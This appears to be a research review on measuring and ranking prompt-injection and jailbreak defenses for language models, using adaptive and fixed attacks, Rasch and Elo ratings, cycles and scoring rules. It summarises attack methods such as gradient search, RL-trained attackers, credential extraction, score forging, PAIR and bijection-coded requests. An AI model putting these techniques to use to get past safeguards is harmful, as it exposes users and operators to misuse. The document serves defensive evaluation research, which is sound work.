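The choice of attacker changed the success rates but not the order of the defenders. Opus was the strongest attacker and GPT-5.4 the weakest, but against all three attackers, Opus was at least as resistant as GPT-5.4, which was at least as resistant as Gemini. The order did change between scenarios. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, attackers extracted another user's password from a coding assistant's context 50% of the time when the defender was Opus and 5% of the time when it was Gemini. When the attacker instead forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, the attack succeeded against Gemini 43% of the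 time and never against Opus. The researchers picked these scenarios because of their large gaps in the first results, but the gaps remained in new battles.

Over all 21 scenarios, Kendall's W was only 0.13, which chance alone would reach about 7% of the time. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues has slightly different figures, with success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds and a W of 0.21.)

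### An adaptive attack has no single difficulty

The Rasch model gives each attack a single difficulty, which makes sense when every defense faces the same text. An adaptive attacker writes a different text for each defense, so the difficulty of attack $i$ also depends on the defense $j$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{resist}) = \theta_j - b_{ij}.$$

Adding 1 to a defense's resistance $\theta_j$ and 1 to every $b_{ij}$ in its column does not change any prediction. The same data could therefore come from a strong defense tested against well-adapted attacks or a weak defense tested against poorly adapted ones.

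To measure how much difficulty depends on the pairing of text and model, Jain and colleagues replayed the unchanged texts from 62 successful battles. The texts worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had beaten, and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Texts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 72% of the time, but texts that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time. Some of the gap between 67.2% and 11.8% comes from selection, since choosing the successful prompts from any pool favors those that suit the model they beat. Even so, how hard one of these texts is to resist depends largely on which model is defending.

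A tester can restore a fair comparison by holding the attack procedure constant instead of the prompt. The procedure specifies which model writes the attacks, its instructions, the feedback it receives, and the number of attempts it gets. Each procedure then has a well-defined success rate against each defense, so a table can list procedures as its rows. Testers still have to measure whether different procedures rank the defenses the same way. An expert who invents a new approach for each defense doesn't fit in such a table, because a low success rate could mean that the defense is strong or that the expert spent less time on it.

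Even a fixed procedure may need some tailoring. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses one kind of search throughout and aims it at whatever quantity each defense computes. It also marks the one defense to which the researchers couldn't adapt the attack within their budget, so readers don't mistake a weaker test for a stronger defense.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions. BCT trains the model to give the same output with and without the injection, while ACT trains it to have the same internal activations in both cases. For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker with the same budget of about 19,200 attempts, then gave it eight tries on each of 108 new tasks.

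| Test on GPT-OSS-20B | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, OPI | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| Fixed prompts, AlpacaFarm | 39.3% | 27.6% |
| Fixed prompts, SEP | 21.7% | 14.7% |
| Trained attacker, AlpacaFarm tasks | 37.0% | 57.4% |

BCT is better on all three sets of fixed prompts, but ACT is better against the trained attacker, where the 95% intervals don't overlap. The trained attacker had eight tries per task, so persistence could explain part of the reversal. On AlpacaFarm, ready-made templates succeeded against ACT 39.3% of the time, slightly more often than the trained attacker did with eight tries. The attacker evidently missed some known attacks that work against ACT, and a better attacker might shrink or remove ACT's lead.

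Fixed prompts can also completely hide a difference between defenses. On Qwen3-8B, ACT and BCT both kept the success rate of fixed prompts below 5%, but the trained attacker succeeded on 59% of tasks against ACT and 94% against BCT.

### Twelve defenses, before and after

The best-known study of adaptive attacks on language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. They attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

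The team used four kinds of attacker: a method that adjusts the text using the model's internal gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search that keeps promising texts and varies them, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the kind they thought most likely to work and followed the defense's original test. They warn that the headline rates are therefore not comparable across defenses.

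One part of the study does allow a comparison. Nasr and colleagues ran the same automated search, with up to 800 queries per task on up to 80 AgentDojo tasks, against seven add-on defenses and against no defense. They also ran one fixed attack template. Here are the success rates with two of the underlying models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, search |
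|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeat the request | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |

On Gemini, the order mostly stays the same. Only 3 of the 28 pairs of defenses reverse, and PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injected instructions, remains the strongest. On Llama, 9 of the 28 pairs reverse. Four of those involve Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, which is among the weakest defenses against the fixed template but second only to PIGuard against the search. None of the nine reversals is reliable, because the gaps under the fixed template are all 10 points or less and each cell has only about 80 tasks.

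Four of the Llama rows are at 99% or 100% under the search, so a single task decides their order. Rates this close to the maximum hide differences between defenses, but they don't reverse the ranking. One defense may still take much more work to beat than another, which a smaller budget would reveal. For example, Protect AI and Model Armor are both at 90% on Gemini, but successful searches took a median of 30 queries against Protect AI and 22 against Model Armor. These medians leave out the tasks on which the search failed, so they understate the effort needed against a defense like PIGuard.

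Fixed tests have the opposite problem, a floor. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the fixed template had a 0% success rate against every defense, so its results could not distinguish between them. The search's success rate ranged from 47% with spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI, so the defenses did differ.

Together, the contest's human participants were stronger attackers than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both covered, the search succeeded on 69%, the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and the participants together succeeded on all of them. A defense that ranks well against the search may therefore have a weakness that only a person would find.

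A later study put PIGuard at the other end of the ranking. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses, including their own, on two small models, averaging results separately over five families of fixed attacks and six adaptive procedures. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded against PIGuard 3.3% of the time, the second-lowest rate, but adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time, the highest rate and slightly above the 32.1% with no defense. For the defense that repeats the user's request, the rate barely changed, from 17.1% under fixed attacks to 16.3% under adaptive ones.

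If "no defense" is counted as a ninth option, 9 of the 36 pairs reverse order between the fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and 14 do on Llama 3.1 8B. PIGuard is in seven of the reversed pairs on each model. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. This difference in cases could move some defenses up or down the ranking, though probably not from second place to last.

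PIGuard was among the most resistant defenses under Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks and the least resistant under He and colleagues'. The two teams used different models and attacks. The filter may also have been stricter in one setup, in which case the studies did not test quite the same defense. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini, PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, the share was 64% with the filter and 62% without it. A filter that blocks little ordinary text is probably also easier for an attacker to get past, though neither team tested this explanation.

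### The case for fixed tests

Adaptive tests are expensive. He and colleagues used 40 cases instead of 420 because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much, and Jain and colleagues' 945 battles required more than 26,000 model calls. A fixed list of prompts is cheap enough to run on every new version of a product. It is also repeatable, so a developer can see exactly which prompts started or stopped working, whereas an adaptive test changes whenever someone updates the model that writes the attacks.

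Fixed tests also resemble what many real attackers do, which is to copy a prompt that worked for someone else. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tried. A company worried mainly about casual misuse could reasonably give fixed tests a lot of weight.

The weakness of this argument is that the attacks available to copy change over time. Once a skilled attacker publishes a text that beats a particular product, unskilled attackers can use it. When Jain and colleagues replayed such texts, the texts worked again about two thirds of the time. A list compiled before the defense existed contains none of them. Developers can also train on a public list. Nasr and colleagues observe that new attacks often have the least trouble with the very defenses that stop almost everything on public benchmarks.

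New versions of a model are another reason to repeat adaptive tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks were far more effective than fixed ones, and that robustness had risen for some categories of harm and fallen for others. Adaptive test results from an old version may therefore be as poor a guide to a new version as an old list of prompts.

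A fixed test is much better at exposing a weak defense than at confirming a strong one. If a known template succeeds 30% of the time, anyone can exploit the defense today, but a defense with a 0% success rate on that template could still be anywhere in the range that the search found for GPT-5 Mini.

Testers can get some of the benefits of both adaptive and fixed attacks by running an adaptive attack once and reusing the texts that succeed. They need to collect texts from attacks on every defense in the comparison, since a set built against one defense will make that defense look weak. When Jain and colleagues replayed texts against each model and counted only those that had originally beaten one of the other two, the success rates were 2.7% against Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. The live battles gave the same order after 15 rounds.

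## When comparisons between defenses run in a circle

Reversals raise the possibility of a worse problem, a cycle in which defense A does better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No ranking of the three fits all of these comparisons. Mathematicians call this pattern non-transitive, and the standard example is rock-paper-scissors.

Defenses never compete directly, so "A beats B" needs a definition, and researchers use at least three. Each allows a different kind of cycle, and a plain reversal doesn't count as any of them. In a majority cycle, most attackers find A harder than B, most find B harder than C, and most find C harder than A. In a contest cycle, participants who both attack and defend beat one another in a circle. In a best-response cycle, attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other until they return to where they started.

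### Majority cycles

Suppose three attackers have these success rates, in percent.

| | Defense 1 | Defense 2 | Defense 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Attacker 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Attacker 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Defense 1 does better than defense 2 against attackers 1 and 3. Defense 2 does better than defense 3 against attackers 1 and 2, and defense 3 does better than defense 1 against attackers 2 and 3. The better defense in each pair wins against two of the three attackers, but the comparisons form a circle, and all three defenses have an average of 20%.

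The circle comes from counting votes. Averages are numbers, so they can't form one, but here their order depends entirely on how much weight each attacker gets. If attacker 1 makes half of the attempts and the others make a quarter each, the averages are 17.5%, 20% and 22.5%, and defense 1 comes first. Defense 2 comes first if attacker 2 makes half of the attempts instead.

Votes also don't reflect the size of the gaps. If attacker 1 succeeded 90% of the time against defense 3 instead of 30%, every vote would stay the same, but the average success rate against defense 3 would double to 40%. A buyer would then have good reason to avoid it, regardless of the votes.

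A majority cycle among three defenses can occur only if attackers disagree about the order of every pair. Suppose most attackers find B harder than C and most find C harder than A. At least one attacker belongs to both majorities and therefore finds B harder than A, so the attackers cannot all find A harder than B. If three attackers each rank three defenses independently at random, a majority cycle occurs one time in 18.

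Small majority cycles occur in published results. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, Aligner reduced the success of multi-turn and translated attacks more than Hidden State Guard did. Hidden State Guard did better than Llama Guard against multi-turn and persuasion attacks, and Llama Guard did better than Aligner against translated and persuasion attacks. There are 40 ways to choose three attacks and three safeguards from the four attacks and five safeguards tabulated earlier. Four of these form cycles, compared with about two expected if the rankings were unrelated. But the cycle among Aligner, Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard disappears when all 13 attacks are counted, because Hidden State Guard was best or tied for best against 11 of them.

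### Ratings for contests

A contest cycle requires participants that both attack and defend. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to do both, and in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, three models each attacked and defended. The usual way to rank participants is to rate each one on wins and losses.

Most such ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a positive strength $\gamma$ and

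$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, show how this becomes the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Writing each strength as an exponential and rescaling gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}},$$

where $R$ is a player's Elo rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the loser gives points to the winner, and an unexpected result moves more points. With a typical setting, a favorite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

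The Rasch model has the same form as a chess rating model, with a defense's resistance and an attack's difficulty as the two ratings. But a Rasch table only pairs attacks with defenses, whereas any two chess players can play each other.

When every participant attacks and defends, the two kinds of skill can be combined. Let participant $i$ have attack skill $a_i$ and defense skill $d_i$, and suppose the logit of $i$'s success against $j$ is $a_i - d_j$. If each attacks the other, the margin in $i$'s favor is

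$$(a_i-d_j)-(a_j-d_i) = (a_i+d_i)-(a_j+d_j).$$

The participants' sums, $a+d$, therefore determine the outcome of every match, and a cycle is impossible without interactions, where some attackers are unusually good against particular defenders. The sum is also a poor guide for someone buying a defense, because a very strong attacker with a weak defense can have a high rating.

A single rating can't represent a cycle because the differences around any circle add up to zero:

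$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0.$$

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the log odds of winning add up to zero around every group of three players. In a cycle, where each player usually beats the next, all three log odds are positive, so they can't add up to zero. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and so predicts a 50% chance in every game, although paper always beats rock.

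Win rates can fail this test without containing a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is clear, but ratings that fit the first two results would predict that A beats C 69% of the time. The subtitle of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games this way, as transitive but not additive.

### The schedule can decide the ranking

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the three players get equal Elo ratings. If A and C never meet, A is rated 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C. Elo then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, but A would actually win only 25%. If A and B are instead the pair that never meets, B comes first. Even if one game in ten is between A and C, and the other two pairs split the rest equally, A is still rated about 98 points above B, and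 B about 98 above C.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove the general result that at least two schedules lead to different final ratings unless the true win rates fit the additive model exactly. Each fixed schedule that connects all the players still leads to a single set of ratings, so ratings can settle and look reliable even though another schedule would have given different ones.

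A bad schedule can put players in the wrong order even when no cycle exists. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players in which each stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but they never meet. Player 2 plays only the champion and player 4, while player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. The resulting Elo ratings predict that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98% of the time. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the ratings of players 2 and 3 had narrow confidence intervals that were far apart, so more games on the same schedule would not have revealed the mistake.

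Attack contests have uneven schedules whenever people choose their own targets. A defense that has faced only weak attackers is in the same position as player 3, and its rating depends on a guess about how it would do against strong ones.

### Separating the order from the cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of contest results into a part that one rating per player explains and a remainder. They convert each win rate to log odds and average each player's row to get that player's rating $r_i$. The differences $r_i-r_j$ are the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

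For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%. The log odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41. The row averages are 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C, so the transitive part favors A over B by 0.33, B over C by 0.33 and A over C by 0.65. The cyclic part adds 1.06 to the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The transitive part alone would predict that A beats C 66% of the time, but A actually does so 40% of the time.

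Multidimensional Elo keeps the cyclic part by giving each player extra numbers. In its simplest form, each player has a rating $r$ and two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-y_ix_j).$$

The added term changes sign when the players swap places, because one player's advantage is the other's disadvantage. If three players' coordinates are vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart, each player has the same advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

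Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. The multidimensional version got all three right, predicting win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the multidimensional version uses three numbers per program, or 24 in total, to describe only 28 win rates.

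Lin and Wu's alternative is easier to interpret. Each player has one rating and one category, and a small table records how much better or worse each category does against another than the ratings predict. For attacks and defenses, the categories could be kinds of attack, such as translation, and kinds of safeguard, such as input filters.

The same split works for a table of agents and tasks, and so for one of defenses and attacks. Each score is the defense's average skill minus the attack's average difficulty, plus a remainder. Balduzzi and colleagues treat that remainder as a cyclic part too, which can mislead. Here the remainder is the interaction between attack and defense, which can exist without any reversals. A large "cyclic part" in a table of attack success rates is therefore not evidence that any defenses form a cycle.

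### When a wrong model predicts well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, the card game Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two language models' answers. Bradley-Terry failed on all eight, with p-values of 0.001 or lower. A failure doesn't establish a cycle, since uneven gaps or changes in players' skill could also cause the failure.

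Even so, Elo or a similar single-rating system predicted the next result best in seven of the eight. In tennis, the average prediction error (log loss, where guessing scores 0.693) was 0.624 for Elo and 0.637 for multidimensional Elo. Predicting from each pair's past win rate gave 0.682. Multidimensional Elo did better on Hearthstone, scoring 0.685 to Elo's 0.690. Hearthstone results are hard to predict, so both improved only slightly on guessing, but multidimensional Elo's improvement was about 2.5 times as large as Elo's.

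The amount of data explains this. A system's prediction error has two parts, the error of the best fit its model allows and the error added by learning that fit from limited results. A richer model reduces the first part but increases the second. The tennis players had about 52 matches each, while the Hearthstone data had over 4,600 games for each of 27 types of deck. Tang and colleagues found that the second part was usually the larger when the data had fewer than about 1,000 games per player (total games divided by number of players).

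By that standard, the Tensor Trust data are sparse, with about 128 attacks per player. A single rating would probably predict them better than a multidimensional one, even if real cycles existed. Xu and colleagues' table has about 26,000 results for 23 attacks and models, or roughly 1,130 each. That is near the point where a multidimensional rating starts to help.

On Chatbot Arena, both kinds of model did almost equally well, even with more than 23,000 comparisons per language model. Cycles in people's preferences between chatbots therefore seem to be weak or rare. This is little evidence about attacks, because judging which answer is better is a different task from getting past a defense.

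### Attackers and defenders who keep adjusting

If we read each row in the table of three attackers as a method that any attacker can adopt, the operator and attackers can also keep switching in an endless cycle. When the operator uses defense 1, the best attack is method 2, which succeeds 30% of the time. The operator switches to defense 2, which cuts the rate to 10%, so attackers switch to method 3. The operator then switches to defense 3, attackers switch to method 1, and the operator returns to defense 1. Picking one of the three defenses at random each time ends the cycle, because every method then succeeds 20% of the time.

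The chase also requires the operator to choose one defense before seeing the attack. *MAGIC* (2026) describes red-teaming as a game in which the defender replies after seeing the attack. The game's equilibrium requires the defender to have the best reply to every possible attack, including those the attacker isn't using. A defender that achieved this would have no reason to change its strategy.

Real training may fall short of that. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, warn that a model trained against a changing attacker can become more vulnerable to earlier attacks, which they call defense adversarial forgetting. They define it as

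$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

where the average is over attacks $x$ that the attacker was using successfully at time $t_0$. A clearly positive $F$ means that those attacks work even better later on. Their remedy is to save successful attacks and mix them into later training.

This measure can miss a best-response cycle. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time against version 1 of a model, 5% against version 2 and 60% against version 3. $F$ is zero between versions 1 and 3, although the old weakness has returned. To detect the cycle, a tester would have to rerun old attacks on every version and look for success rates that fall and then rise again.

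The largest experiment of this kind shows progress more than cycling. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and defending models against each other. The attacker found a method that worked, the defenders learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender. If the two sides had only been cycling, later attackers should have lost their advantage over some earlier defenders. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside their training also rose fairly steadily.

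These are averages over many attacks, so individual weaknesses could still have returned. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always work on the others. This is evidence that an attack's success depends partly on which defender it faces, but attackers and defenders could both still have improved steadily overall.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, come closest to claiming that attacks on language models are non-transitive. They trained groups of small attacking and defending models over 15 rounds and found that the variance of the results rose and then fell. They interpret this as a "spinning top" pattern, after the theory that complex games have many cycles at middling skill and few at the highest skill.

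Variance is weak evidence for that claim because it would also rise and fall in a game without cycles if the players' skills first spread out and then converged. Attack success rates generally rose with later attackers and fell with later defenders, which looks much like a consistent order. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) uses a more direct method. It uses a table of results between players at different rating levels to group strategies by which ones beat which. The size of the groups at each level indicates how much non-transitivity there is.

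### Looking for cycles in attack arenas

An arena that pits many attackers against many defenders is the natural place to look for a cycle. *ACEA* (Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena) connects any attacking program and any defending program to a shared target model. When a defense blocks an attack, the arena still sends the attack to the target and scores the hidden reply, so testers can tell whether the attack would have succeeded without the defense. This matters because the target's own refusals can make a useless defense look good. In one run, a minimal filter had a perfect record over 30 rounds without blocking anything, because the target refused every attack.

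The main experiment has only one attacker, so it can't show a cycle across attackers. It compares two designs of defense, each with a large and a small language model behind it. These are the attack success rates on the three targets that faced more than one defense, in percent. (The researchers worked out which models the targets were from usage logs, and are less sure about Gemini.)

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
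|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter, large model | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Three-stage filter, small model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal filter, large model | 4.4 | 0 | 63.3 |
| Minimal filter, small model | 13.3 | 0 | 70.0 |

The defenses rank in the same order on GPT-4o and Ministral 3B. On Gemini, one of the three-stage filters ranks last because of a single successful attack in 30 rounds. That could easily be chance, since three runs of the weakest defense on GPT-4o gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

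In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the defenders ranked in the same order against all three attackers, allowing for ties, so there is no majority cycle. A contest cycle is also unlikely, because Claude Opus 4.6 was both the strongest attacker and the most resistant defender against each attacker.

A brief search of research papers found no study that directly measured a cycle in attacks on language models, though one may exist. Reversals are well documented, but cycles are so far mostly a theoretical possibility, apart from small ones in selected results like Xu and colleagues'. It would also be hard to establish a cycle from runs as short as *ACEA*'s, because chance can easily reverse a comparison over 30 rounds.

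## What a robustness score can report

Even if cycles are rare, reversals are common enough that ranking defenses in a single order requires choosing a rule for combining success rates, and different rules can put different defenses first. This invented table shows results for three kinds of attacker against three defenses, and its last three rows each apply a different scoring rule. All figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defense.

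| | Defense 1 | Defense 2 | Defense 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attackers | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Automated attackers | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert attackers | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Plain average | 30.7 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Weighted average (90%, 9%, 1%) | 3.5 | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| Worst case | 80 | 45 | 50 |

Defense 3 has the best unweighted average, and defense 2 has the best worst case. Defense 1 has the best weighted average if novices make 90% of the attempts, automated attackers 9% and experts 1%. Even if all nine success rates were exact, the three rules would still give different winners.

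### Averages depend on the list of attacks

A plain average gives every row the same weight, so it describes robustness against whatever mix of attacks the tester collected. If the tester adds two near-copies of the automated attack, the averages become 22.4%, 24.0% and 22.8%, and defense 1 moves from last place to first. Adding two near-copies of the expert attack instead would give 50.4%, 34.0% and 34.8%, which puts defense 2 first. The worst cases stay at 80%, 45% and 50%, because a copy does no more damage than the original.

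Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, simply counted each model's serious violations over 1,000 prompts. Ten professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, 91.5% of them without aiming at any particular model, which guards against bias from targeting. Of the eight models, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 violations and GPT-4o came last with 67. The margins of error of the next five models all overlapped with Gemini's, so the count was of little use to buyers choosing among the top six.

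A weighted average replaces the accidental mix with an estimate of who will attack. If the weights are right, the score is the share of real attempts that will succeed, which is what an operator with many small incidents wants to know. But which defense scores best can depend on the weights. If automated attackers stay at 9% of attempts, defense 3 overtakes defense 1 once experts make more than 8.5%. Weights can also include harm. If an expert's success does more than nine times as much damage as anyone else's, defense 3 is again the better choice, even if experts make only 1% of attempts.

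Logs of past attacks are the obvious source of weights, but they omit attackers who succeeded unnoticed, and the mix of attackers can change once people learn where a product is weak. Novices copy experts, as the Tensor Trust players did. If one novice in ten gets an expert's attack and has the same success with it, the weighted averages rise to 10.5% for defense 1 and 10.0% for defense 3, so a buyer who chose defense 1 for its strength against novices would have been better off with defense 3.

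### The worst case depends on who tried

Scoring a defense by the most successful attack against it assumes that a real attacker will find that attack or one as good. That assumption is sensible when the attacker is patient and a single success would be very harmful. Near-copies of an attack don't matter under this scoring because only the most successful attack counts.

The weakness of the worst case is that it depends on the strongest attack anyone tried. Without the experts, the worst cases in the table would be 10%, 20% and 20%, and defense 1 would look safest. If someone later found an attack that succeeds 60% of the time against defense 2, defense 3 would rank first. Further testing can only raise a maximum, so a defense that many people have attacked can look worse than one that few have. Chance also tends to raise the maximum as more attacks are tried. If 30 attacks each succeed 10%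 of the time and the tester makes 100 attempts with each, the highest measured rate will be about 16% on average, compared with about 12.5% for three attacks.

When attackers are strong enough to break every system, all systems have the same worst case, so it can't be used to rank them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, but the time needed varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Over six months, the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

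A worst-case score can rank defenses by the effort needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the risk of a successful attack against the total computation the attacker has spent, so methods that need very different amounts of computation can be compared. But the effort needed also depends on the attack. Attacks that use a model's gradients took much more computation against larger models, while larger size gave little extra protection against templates that need little computation. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

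### A fitted score with a warning attached

The Rasch model gives the three defenses resistances of −0.22, 0.04 and 0.18, so defense 3 ranks first. The plain averages give the same order, as they do for any complete table. A fitted score is more useful when some cells are missing, and it can be reported with a measure of how badly the model fits.

One such measure takes the gap between the predicted and actual rate in each cell, divides it by its standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. With 100 attempts per cell, the total here is about 46, whereas tables that fit the model would average 4. Defenses 1 and 2 account for 42 of the 46. For example, the model predicts that experts beat defense 1 in 64% of attempts, but the rate in the table is 80%. A buyer should therefore not rely on the single scores of these two defenses.

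The buyer can't use the misfit total to decide which defense to choose instead. The total also grows with the amount of data, and the same nine rates would give only about 9 with 20 attempts per cell. The largest error in percentage points, 16 here, is therefore a better guide to whether the misfit matters.

### Letting a game set the weights

Weights can also come from game theory. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method for agents and tasks that can be applied to defenses and attacks, with one player picking a defense and the other picking an attack. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, which may be random mixtures, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The attacker's equilibrium mixture supplies the weights for the average.

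In the table of three defenses, experts do best against every defense, so the attacker always picks them and the equilibrium score equals the worst case. The equilibrium score and the worst case differ when no attack is best everywhere. Suppose attack 1 succeeds 60% of the time against defense A and 10% against defense B, while attack 2 succeeds 20% and 50% of the time. The plain averages are 40% for A and 30% for B. Adding two near-copies of attack 2 reverses the order, to 30% for A and 40% for B. At the equilibrium, the attacker uses attack 1 in 37.5% of attempts and attack 2 in the other 62.5%, and the success rate is 35% against either defense. Copies of attack 2 would split its 62.5% and leave the success rate unchanged.

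A and B tie at 35% because every defense that the defending player uses at the equilibrium gets the same score. Otherwise, the player would drop the worse one. The tie makes sense for an operator who can switch between A and B at random, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to choose one.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to three players to rate chatbots on prompts that the public submits. One player picks a prompt and the other two each pick a model. The prompt player scores when the two models' answers differ in quality. Such games can have many equilibria, and the usual way to choose one starts with equal weight on every prompt, so duplicate prompts affect the ratings again. Liu and colleagues start instead from a measure of variety that counts identical prompts as one.

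Liu and colleagues tested the equilibrium ranking on 500 prompts and 17 models, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged every answer, which may have helped it rank first, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but that doesn't explain why the copies lowered its Elo rank and not its equilibrium rank. The guarantee that copies won't change the equilibrium ranking doesn't extend to near-copies, although the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually when those were added. The prompts were ordinary requests, whereas attackers who keep rewording one jailbreak would produce mostly near-copies.

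### Publishing the spread

All of these rules start from one success rate per attack, but most attacks have settings, and the success rate depends on them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes that researchers publish results for every setting they tried, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

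It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting worked.

The paper tests these measures on two attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt after each reply. Bijection learning hides the request in an invented code. The researchers tried nine settings for PAIR and 36 for bijection learning.

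| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

A defender would want the extra column because the worst single setting can understate the risk. On Llama 3.1 8B, that setting gets 17% of the requests answered, but an attacker who tries all 36 settings gets 43% answered.

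Within each attack, the best rate, the mean and union coverage all put the models in the same order, so the choice of measure affects the reported size of the risk more than the ranking. The choice of attack affects the ranking more. Mistral is slightly more resistant than Qwen3 0.6B to PAIR but much less resistant to bijection learning, perhaps because a model as small as Qwen3 0.6B often fails to learn the code the attack teaches.

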